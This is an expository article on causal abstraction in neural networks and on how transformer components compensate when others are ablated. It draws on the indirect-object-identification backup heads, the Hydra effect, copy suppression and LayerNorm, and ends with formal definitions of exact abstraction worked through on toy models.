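# Causal abstraction of neural networks whose components compensate for one another

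## Neural networks as causal models, and what compensation is

Causal abstraction is a framework for explaining a neural network, which has thousands or millions of activations, with a simpler causal model that has a handful of variables a person can name. Researchers check such an explanation by changing a variable in the simple model and the matching activations in the network, then comparing the results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which algorithms trained networks run. Compensation complicates this check. When an experimenter removes or alters one part of the network, other parts change what they contribute, and the output moves less than the explanation predicted, sometimes hardly at all. Researchers who study language models call this self-repair.

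### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on compensation comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language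 Models* (2023) describes as a two-layer feedforward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network rescales the residual stream by a normalisation factor and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding. This gives one number, the logit, for each vocabulary item, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because everything enters the stream by addition, the logit of any given token splits into a sum with one term per component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count as a component anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole attention layer down to a single neuron. If the normalisation factor stays fixed, then

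logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

where Cᵢ is the output of component i, w is a vector that belongs to the token in question, and b is a constant. A researcher can therefore see how much each component adds to the right answer, and can see those amounts change after an intervention.

### Causal models and hard interventions

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one mechanism per variable. A mechanism is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. A solution is an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies every mechanism. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, the model has exactly one solution.

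A feedforward network fits this definition. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply it to transformers: the input text supplies the outside conditions, the activations and logits are the variables those conditions determine, and running the network computes the solution.

A hard intervention, usually written do(Z = z′), replaces the mechanisms of some chosen variables Z with constants z′. All other mechanisms stay the same, so variables downstream of Z are computed as before, but from the new values. After an ablation, a later attention head therefore applies the same function to a different input, and any compensation it produces comes from how its existing weights respond to that input.

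In most sciences a hard intervention is an idealisation. Drugs and electrodes disturb more than their target, and nobody can set one variable of an economy and leave the rest alone. But a neural network is a program, so the experimenter can pause the computation anywhere, overwrite a number and let it continue. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies in this respect, and argue that claims about networks should therefore meet a very high standard of experimental testing. The difficulty with networks is interpretation. McGrath and colleagues point out that the analyst knows the whole causal model, including every parameter, but that almost none of those parameters has an obvious meaning.

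### A high-level model of a network that adds

The remedy is a second, smaller causal model that serves as the proposed explanation. It is called the high-level model, and the network itself is the low-level model. An example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that takes three numbers and returns their sum, with three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, between input and output. Even if the network always gets the sum right, we don't yet know how it does so. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S1, stores the third number separately as w, and then adds S1 and w. The alignment is a further hypothesis about where these variables are in the network, in this case S1 in L3 and w in L1.

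On the input [1, 3, 5] the high-level model has S1 = 4 and returns 9. On [4, 5, 6] it has S1 = 9 and returns 15. Now run the model on [1, 3, 5] but set S1 to 9, the value from the other run. The answer is 9 + 5 = 14. The same operation on the network is to process [1, 3, 5] while giving L3 the activation it had on [4, 5, 6]. If the network then returns 14, that is a piece of evidence that L3 carries S1. If network and model agree in this way on all inputs, the evidence is complete, at least for that variable and that kind of intervention. A network that merely adds correctly can fail the test, because correct sums do not require any neuron to hold 1 + 3. (The formal definition of abstraction makes "agree" precise.)

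### Ablation and activation patching

The swap in the addition example takes its value from a particular second input. In an ablation, which is cruder, the experimenter replaces a component's output with something meant to carry none of the relevant information, to see what the network does without it. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some sample of text, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another, usually unrelated, input.

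None of these methods cleanly removes a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's resting value. Mueller also relays an example of the problem with mean ablation. If the activations of two neurons lie around a circle, their average is the centre, a point they never occupy on any input. Resample ablation uses values that do occur, but the result depends on which values are drawn. McGrath and colleagues took replacement values from 15 other prompts, found substantial variance between them, and had to average.

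Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one with the same wording apart from the fact asserted, and record the component's activation on each. A dose λ of +1 leaves the component at its natural value, −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt, and 0 puts it halfway, where it no longer favours either answer. A replacement value v has the dose

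λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation then has a dose of −2, which more than reverses the signal. If the neuron's average over a large sample happens to be 2.5, mean ablation has a dose of +0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place. Both experiments would go into a paper as "we ablated the neuron". With another pair of prompts the doses would differ again, since it is the data that fixes them and not the experimenter.

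Activation patching also takes a value from another run, but the experimenter chooses that run deliberately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. A run on "The capital of Germany is" gives "Berlin". The experimenter then repeats the Germany run, replacing one component's activation with the stored value from the France run, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely. If it does, the component holds information that affects the answer. The causal-abstraction literature calls this operation an interchange intervention. The Germany prompt would be the base input, the France prompt would be the source input, and a high-level model would have to predict the result in advance.

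### Direct effect and total effect

Two measures of a component's importance are in common use, and compensation drives them apart. Write Y(u) for the output on input u. The total effect of changing a component Z to the value z′ is the change in output when everything downstream is free to respond:

total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

This is what an ablation experiment measures. The direct effect is the change in output when every other variable M stays at the value m(u) that it had in the intact run:

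direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

In a transformer, a component's direct effect on a logit is easy to calculate because it is the change in the component's own term of the sum. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. One would expect the total effect to be larger, because the ablation deletes the component's own term and should also damage later components that relied on it.

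A small case from Rushing and Nanda shows what is going on. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. The experimenter ablates it with a value from unrelated text, whose own contribution is close to zero, so the direct effect is about −0.5. If nothing downstream responded, the logit would fall by 0.5. It falls by 0.2. Later parts of the network have made up the rest:

compensation = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

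If the logit had not moved, compensation would have been complete, at 0.5. A rise of 0.1 would mean that the network had more than compensated for the loss of the head. A fall of 0.7 would give −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage rather than self-repair, meaning that later components do worse without the head.

We can also find out where the 0.3 came from by comparing each later layer's direct effect in the intact network with its direct effect after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues do this and add up the differences. Some of the compensation may come from the final normalisation rather than from any layer. Ablating a head usually changes the normalisation factor, which rescales every term in the sum, and Rushing and Nanda include this effect in their measure.

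### Compensation, redundancy and dormant backups

Compensation is a change in other components' contributions that offsets part or all of an intervention's effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model that has an input u, a component x that copies u, and an output y = x + f(x, u). They ask which functions f keep y the same when an experimenter sets x to 0. One is f = −x, which they call erasure. It always cancels x, so y is 0 with or without the intervention. The other, which they call self-repair, has f = 0 when x = u and f = u otherwise. If u = 4, y is 4 in the intact model and still 4 after x is set to 0.

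Suppose an interchange intervention sets x in the toy example to 9 instead of 0. The function f again supplies 4, so the output is 13, whereas without f it would have been 9. f completely hides the effect of a zero ablation but exaggerates the effect of this swap. Whether a component compensates therefore depends on the intervention.

Both toy functions have counterparts in the current literature. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a primary component, which performs the function in the intact network, and a dormant backup, whose ablation has little effect while the primary is present but a large effect after the primary is removed. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything switches on. In their account, the compensating component is a counterweight that always opposes the primary, and an ablation only removes this opposition. They model its contribution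 to the answer as a straight line in the dose λ, own + γλ, with a negative slope γ. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the counterweight contributes −1 in the intact network, +1 when the primary's signal is neutral and +3 when it is reversed. Someone who compared the intact network with only one ablation would see the contribution rise from −1 to +1 and might well report a backup. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence covers a single true/false task in four models and some of the heads in one much-studied circuit, so it does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere. Both kinds of component compensate in the sense defined above.

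Redundancy is different because the remaining component behaves as it did before the other was removed. Mueller borrows a stock example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. Without one of the throws, the bottle still breaks. The neural version is a pair of neurons that both excite a third, where either alone brings the third close to its maximum activation, so removing one changes little. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's hits the bottle only if she fails to throw. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classes the known backup heads under it. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of the simultaneous kind in a large language model, where the effects of several components with similar effects usually just add up.

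| Second component | Its output in the intact network | Effect of removing it alone | Its output once the primary is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | no bearing on the answer | none | no bearing on the answer |
| Redundant | at full strength | almost none | the same |
| Dormant backup | little or nothing | almost none | rises |
| Counterweight | opposes the answer | the answer gets stronger | opposes less, or supports |

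Single ablations cannot distinguish the first three rows of the table. Gong and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical on every measurement of the individual component in the intact network. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the primary present and once with it removed, and score how much the effect grows. This separates backups from irrelevant components, but it would not by itself separate backups from redundant components, since the second neuron of a saturating pair also starts to matter when the first is removed. To tell those two apart, one has to check whether the component's own output changes when the primary is removed.

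### What fails when a prediction fails

According to the explanation of the adding network, L3 carries S1, so the swap should give 14. If the network compensates, however, it can still return 9 because L2 offsets the change. The network may well add 1 and 3 and then add 5, with L3 normally holding the intermediate value and L2 standing in when someone disturbs L3. Taken at face value, though, the result would mean that L3 plays no part in the sum, and a test of L2 alone might lead to the same conclusion about L2.

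McGrath and colleagues end by asking whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that act once that layer is gone. Gong and colleagues observe that an account of which components produce a behaviour can be right about the intact network but incomplete under the intervention used to test it. The problem is sharper for causal abstraction, where an explanation combines a claim about the computation (the network goes by way of S1) with a claim about location (S1 is in L3). Compensation makes predictions based on the location fail, which raises the question of whether the whole explanation is wrong or only the claim about L3.

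## How language models compensate when a component is removed

### The indirect object circuit and its backups

The compensation in the adding network was hypothetical, but the first known case in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). One can solve it by listing the names so far, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. They measure performance by the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the margin averaged 3.56 and GPT-2 small preferred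 the right name 99.3% of the time.

Their explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads, meaning a subset of the model's components that together perform the task. Each head gives every token so far a weight and gathers information mainly from the tokens with high weights, which it is said to attend to. Some heads in the IOI circuit detect the repeated name, and others steer later heads away from it. Three name-mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (L is the layer and H the head), then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Two negative name-mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the same name but lower its logit.

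To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, which removes the information about the right name but keeps the grammar. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the ablated network, they found other heads compensating for the loss. They labelled eight of these the backup name movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. The word "dormant" fits these heads only loosely, because in the intact network four of them already behaved much like name movers, though with small effects, while two copied both names equally and two attended mainly to the repeated name. After the ablation, the negative name movers also reduced the margin less than before, and one of them, L10H7,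 began to increase it.

In July 2026 Gong and colleagues reported new measurements of the same circuit. Removing the three primaries lowered the intact margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%, while the eight backups' combined contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primaries and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also checked that the backups' response preserves the answer. They removed the primaries while holding the backups at the outputs they had in the intact network, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11 when they could respond, about twice as much, so other components presumably make up part of the difference when they cannot. The backups also contributed more as the experimenters removed one, two and then three primaries.

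The backups led Wang and colleagues to test their circuit in a second way. They first asked whether the circuit alone, with every other head ablated, gives about the same margin as the whole network. A cruder circuit without backups or negative heads passes this test, with a gap of only 0.1. They then asked whether circuit and network still agree after an experimenter removes the same heads K from both:

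incompleteness = |margin(circuit without K) − margin(network without K)|

The cruder circuit does badly here because it stops working without its name movers, while the network keeps working. The full circuit, which includes the known backups, does well when K is a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even the full circuit badly mispredicts the effects of some combinations of ablations.

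### The Hydra effect

The IOI evidence comes from one artificial task in a small model. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. For each ablation, they compared the later layers' direct effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer with those in the intact run.

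When they ablated attention layer 18 on one such prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the intact network, many of the later MLP layers lower the logit of the preferred answer, partly erasing what the attention layers have added. After the ablation there was less to erase, and these MLP layers lowered the logit less. In the earlier terms, they are counterweights, whereas attention layer 20 is closer to a backup.

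Across all the prompts, the compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect, at least in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 1.0 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by about 0.3 on average. The relationship was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes and almost all of the compensation came from the erasure MLPs. In earlier layers, the attention layers did more of the compensating.

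In the earliest and last layers, a layer's direct effect poorly predicts how the rest of the network responds when that layer is ablated. The early layers add almost nothing to the answer directly, but ablating them has large total effects because later layers use their output. The last layers have few or no layers after them that could respond.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using text from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. Most experiments used a million tokens. Because a given head matters on few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

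Every model compensated for the removal of many heads in its later layers, but on average the compensation was incomplete. The change in the logit from ablating a single head varied widely from one token to the next. The direct effects of L20H14 in Pythia-410M are sizeable but not clearly related to the effects of ablating it. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the direct effect, so the correct token had a higher logit without the head. Smaller ablations did not give cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues had obtained with layers, although Rushing and Nanda had expected them to.

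Part of the compensation needs no later head or neuron at all. The final normalisation step, LayerNorm, divides by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Suppose an experimenter ablates a head so late that only this step can respond, and the factor changes from S to S′. The change in the right token's logit is then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (direct effect of the ablation)

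If the logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The ratio tends to exceed 1 because the output of a head that promotes the right token usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of other components that promote it, so replacing it shortens the residual stream vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

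Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% because some of the raw ratios were enormous, and they advise reading the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a measurement. LayerNorm also doesn't explain the IOI backups, which kept about 80% of the growth in their importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its values from the intact model.

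Rushing and Nanda traced the other mechanism, anti-erasure, to individual MLP neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is removed. If a head adds x to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most active neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensate on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. The layer's response also includes small changes in many other neurons, in both directions, which largely cancel out.

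### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a fairly full explanation of one compensating component, L10H7, the stronger of the two negative name movers, by studying it on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already occurred. L10H7 attends back to that earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head follows the same general rule on IOI sentences, lowering the logit of a predicted word that already appears in the text. The rule is unhelpful there because the predicted word is the correct name.

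To measure how much of the head's effect this rule explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in the head's output except copy suppression. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as mean-ablating the head's whole direct contribution did, so they claim that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. The same procedure gives only 45% when the effect is measured by the absolute change in prediction error on each token.

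Copy suppression compensates for ablations automatically. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of the name, so L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and added up the changes in every later head's contribution to the margin. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total. They also compensate for each other, because a prediction that L10H7 fails to suppress reaches L11H10 at full strength.

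The backups account for much of the remainder. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights that when a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backups attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads therefore subtract less and the backups add more.

### What a high-level model would have to match

Suppose a high-level model of IOI has a variable for the remaining name, aligned with the three name movers. The error in its predictions under ablation depends first on how complete the compensation is. When compensation is 70%, as in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, the high-level model predicts the right direction of change in the logit but overstates its size. In GPT-2 small, compensation is so nearly complete that the margin barely moves, and the name movers look nearly irrelevant. If the high-level model predicts only the chosen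 name, not the margin, even moderate compensation can determine whether a prediction is right.

The regularity of compensation matters at least as much as its size. If compensation always restored 70% of a loss, a high-level model would need only one added mechanism to predict the network's response well. The layer results in Chinchilla come close to this, since McGrath and colleagues found that compensation in the middle layers was approximately linear in the direct effect. Compensation for single heads on ordinary text is much less regular. Summing over a layer and using prompts of the same form may average out variation in the individual components. If so, a high-level model with one average correction would do well on a dataset overall but poorly on individual sentences.

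It also matters whether a component responds to the absence of the primary or to the content the primary carries. An interchange intervention replaces the name movers' activation with an ordinary one that carries a different name, so their signal is still present. LayerNorm depends on the length of the residual stream and not on the name, so it should hardly respond to a swap that leaves the length unchanged. Copy suppression depends on content, so if the swapped-in name also occurs in the sentence, L10H7 should attend to it and lower its logit. This would reduce the swap's effect much as L10H7 reduces the effect of an ablation.

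It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part that raises the right name's logit and the rest, then altered what the later heads received when computing where to attend. Removing the part that raises the logit barely changed most backup heads' contributions. These heads must therefore respond to something else in the name movers' output, since the missing prediction of the name does not activate them on its own. That other information might still depend on the name, or it might indicate only that some head has supplied one.

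The original ablation offers weak evidence that the backups respond to more than whether some name has been written. As Wang and colleagues explain, their averages remove the particular name but preserve whatever is constant, including the fact that the head is writing a name. If the backups responded only to that fact, they should not have taken over, but they did. The evidence is weak because an average over many names may not resemble any activation the backups normally receive.

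### Why networks compensate

Compensation seems to waste parameters, since nobody ablates heads while a model is in use. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so trains it to work without them. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a model trained without any form of it, but it may still strengthen compensation in models trained with it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout than in GPT-2. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce predictions, while those Pythia models use separate ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

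McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, which would act as a kind of natural dropout and favour networks that can tolerate such damage. They report no experiment that tests this.

The better-supported explanations treat compensation as a side effect. This is close to certain for LayerNorm, where compensation follows from the arithmetic of rescaling. The LayerNorm case is also a reason for caution about ablations in general, since they can put a network into internal states that no input would produce, and some apparent repair may be an accident of those states. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed the models were repairing themselves on purpose and became more doubtful after finding the LayerNorm mechanism.

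Copy suppression is plausibly useful even when no component is removed. L10H7 improves GPT-2 small's predictions on average, and removing its direct contribution turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. That would explain why training keeps such a head, without assuming that it exists to compensate for damage. Why the head forms is less clear. It may develop to curb overconfidence or to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, though McDougall and colleagues regard both explanations as speculative. It may also offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when a model uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, but this does not explain why negative heads also appear in models with separate matrices.

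The leading candidate explanation for the backup heads is what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. It proposes that the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token and that each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can move names, but the earliest usually does so and leaves the later ones nothing to correct. If the earliest head is ablated, the error remains when the stream reaches the later heads, and they would then correct it.

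Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The backup name movers also move names in the intact network on other kinds of text. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that weaken in response to their own output. When they added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added, as one would expect if the output indicates that the task has already been done.

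Some evidence also counts against this hypothesis. Removing induction heads, which continue sequences that have occurred before, does not seem to trigger the same compensation, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. The idea of many interchangeable correctors also does not explain why circuits such as the one for IOI contain chains of heads in which each depends on particular earlier ones. The hypothesis may well hold for name moving and fail for other tasks. Even for name moving, it leaves a central question open, because McDougall and colleagues could not identify the signal that keeps the backup heads inactive.

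## Exact abstraction when two components share one role

A researcher who wants a simple causal model of name moving has to decide whether the variable for the remaining name corresponds to the name movers alone or to the name movers and their backups together. We need an exact definition of when a high-level model is right about a network to see what each choice implies.

### Two routes to the same state

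The definition uses two maps. The state map, τ, takes a complete state of the low-level model, with a value for every activation, and returns a complete state of the high-level model. In the adding network, τ computes the value of S1 from the activation of L3. The intervention map, ω, translates low-level interventions into high-level ones, so "give L3 the activation it had on [4, 5, 6]" becomes "set S1 to 9".

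For any intervention i on the network, there are now two ways to arrive at a high-level state. One can run the network under i and translate the resulting state with τ, or translate i with ω and run the high-level model under the translated intervention. The abstraction is exact if the two routes always agree:

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the high-level model under ω(i)

For every i that ω translates, intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. For that swap on the input [1, 3, 5], abstracting first gives an output of 14. If the network returns 9 because L2 has compensated, intervening first gives 9. One such mismatch is enough to refute an exact abstraction.

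Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced this condition, which they call an exact transformation, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Their models are probabilistic, so they compare distributions over states, whereas the equation above compares single states. They also require ω to preserve order, meaning that if one intervention fixes at least everything that another fixes, the same must be true of their translations.

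Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, tightened the definition, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to networks. Geiger and colleagues later extended the definition to interventions that edit a mechanism instead of replacing it with a constant, which they need for variables spread across many neurons. The core has stayed the same, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, still describes causal abstraction in terms of state maps, intervention maps and whether the two routes agree.

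### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Rubenstein and colleagues let the researcher choose τ and ω separately, and Beckers and Halpern show that this allows too much. In one of their examples, X2 copies X1 in the first model, and X1 and X2 are independent in the second. Suppose the only interventions allowed in the first model set X1, and the only ones allowed in the second set both variables to the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω translate "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1". The two models then give the same results under corresponding interventions, so each is an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first.

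Their remedy is to derive ω from τ. Given a low-level intervention, they apply τ to every complete low-level state compatible with it, including states that the system would never reach by itself. If the results are exactly the high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that one. Otherwise ω is undefined for that intervention, and the abstraction makes no prediction about it.

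Another of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a high-level model that records only how many people in each group vote yes. If someone fixes all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them as yes, every compatible state has a group total of 20, so the translation is "set the total to 20". If someone fixes only voter 3, as a yes, the other 32 can vote either way, so the total can be anything from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention rules out only 0, so ω is undefined for this intervention. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call such a case a partial intervention on a high-level variable. It is their main reason for attaching a set of allowed interventions to every causal model.

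Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every high-level intervention is the translation of some low-level one and, wherever ω translates a low-level intervention, making that intervention and then applying τ gives the same result as making the translated intervention in the high-level model. A strong abstraction is constructive if the low-level variables also divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and possibly one that τ ignores, so that each high-level variable depends only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive under minor technical conditions, which they did not specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive.

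### Three operations that make up an alignment

Geiger and colleagues show that every grouped alignment of this kind is a combination of three operations. Marginalisation drops some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. A variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. A value merge treats several values of a variable as one.

They illustrate the operations with a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for x₂ − x₁, and a third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three neurons. On the input (3, 5), the neurons hold 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Marginalising the third neuron makes the output depend directly on the inputs. Merging the other two gives a single variable, whose value for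 this input is (0, 2), and a value merge then keeps only which input is larger. The resulting high-level model determines which number is larger and returns it.

Geiger and colleagues present this model as an abstraction of the network. It matches the network's output on every input but can fail under intervention. If we keep the input (3, 5) but replace the two neurons' values, (0, 2), with their values on the input (7, 5), which are (2, 0), the high-level model treats the first number as the larger and returns 3. The network returns half of 2 + 0 + 8, which is still 5. They disagree because the value merge discards the size of the difference, and the network's output depends on that size.

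Merging variables and then merging their values can go wrong in science too. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, that have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising the total increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. A diet can raise the total by raising either kind, so setting the total to a given level has no single effect. Beckers and colleagues say that clustering variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. A backup seems to work the same way as its primary, so the pair is a natural candidate for merging.

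### A primary and a backup in three equations

The following network is invented for illustration. Its input s is either +1 or −1, and it has a primary component P, a backup B and an output:

P = s

B = g(s − P), with g above 0 and at most 1

output = sign(P + B)

The sign function returns +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and we can let it return +1 for zero. In the intact network P equals s, B is 0 and the output is s. If an experimenter sets P to some number p, B responds and the sum becomes

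P + B = (1 − g)p + gs

When the input is +1, setting P to 0 removes a contribution of 1, and B restores a fraction g of it. So g measures how complete the compensation is. The average compensation of about 70% in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model would correspond to g = 0.7.

The high-level model has one intermediate variable, S, which copies s and sets the output. The researcher has to decide which part of the network S stands for.

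Suppose S stands for P alone, with P = +1 meaning S = +1 and P = −1 meaning S = −1. This alignment marginalises B. To test it, the experimenter sets P to −s, the value it has on the other input. The high-level model sets S to −s and predicts that the output flips. In the network, the sum is now

−s + 2gs = (2g − 1)s

so the output flips if g is below 1/2 and stays the same if g is above 1/2. Under weak compensation the alignment passes every test of this kind, and under strong compensation it fails every one.

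A zero ablation sets P to 0, which the map does not yet assign to any value of S. The researcher could extend the map to all numbers by letting S be the sign of P, with zero counted as +1. The high-level model then predicts an output of +1 on both inputs, but the network still returns s, so the prediction is wrong on the input −1. Small values of P cause the same kind of error. With g = 0.2 and P = 0.1 on the input −1, the sum is 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12, so the network outputs −1 where the high-level model predicts +1. For every g above 0, some positive value of P is small enough to produce this error, so the extended alignment with P alone is never exact over all settings of P.

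### Merging the primary with its backup

Now suppose that S stands for P and B together and equals the sign of P + B. This is a variable merge followed by a value merge. Unlike the value merge in the network that finds the larger number, this one discards no information that affects the output, because the output depends only on the sign of the sum.

If the experimenter sets P to −s and B to 0, every compatible state has S = −s. The output then flips for any g, as the high-level model predicts.

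Next, the experimenter sets P to 0 and leaves B free. To find ω, we consider every state compatible with P = 0. If B can be any real number, P + B can be positive or negative, so S can have either value and the intervention rules out no high-level state. Only the empty high-level intervention, which sets nothing, also rules out no state, so ω maps the ablation to it. The abstraction therefore predicts an unchanged output, which is correct because the sum is gs, which has the same sign as s. In the voting example, by contrast, ω was undefined because the remaining voters could produce every total except 0.

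Setting B to 0 also translates to the empty intervention, and the output stays the same, as predicted. If the experimenter sets both P and B to 0, every compatible state has S = +1, so the high-level model correctly predicts an output of +1 on both inputs. The merged alignment thus predicts that either ablation alone leaves the output unchanged and that doing both makes the output independent of the input. Gong and colleagues look for the same kind of pattern when they ablate candidate backups with and without the primary.

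The merged alignment can fail when the experimenter clamps P to −s. As with P = 0, B could still give the sum either sign, so the clamp translates to the empty intervention and the abstraction again predicts an unchanged output. But the sum is (2g − 1)s, so the prediction holds only if g exceeds 1/2. On the input +1, g = 0.7 gives a sum of 0.4 and leaves the output unchanged, while g = 0.3 gives a sum of −0.4 and flips the output. At g = 1/2 the sum is 0, and neither alignment is right on both inputs.

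More generally, suppose the experimenter sets P to −cs, which opposes the input with strength c. The sum is then (g − c(1 − g))s, and the output survives only if

g > c/(1 + c)

The network withstands a clamp of strength 3 only if g is above 3/4, and it withstands clamps of every strength only if compensation is complete (g = 1). Even with g = 1, the merged alignment is not exact for every intervention that ω translates. Setting B to −2s makes the sum −s and flips the output, although ω translates this intervention, like the clamps, as the empty one. P cannot compensate for the change because the network computes P before B.

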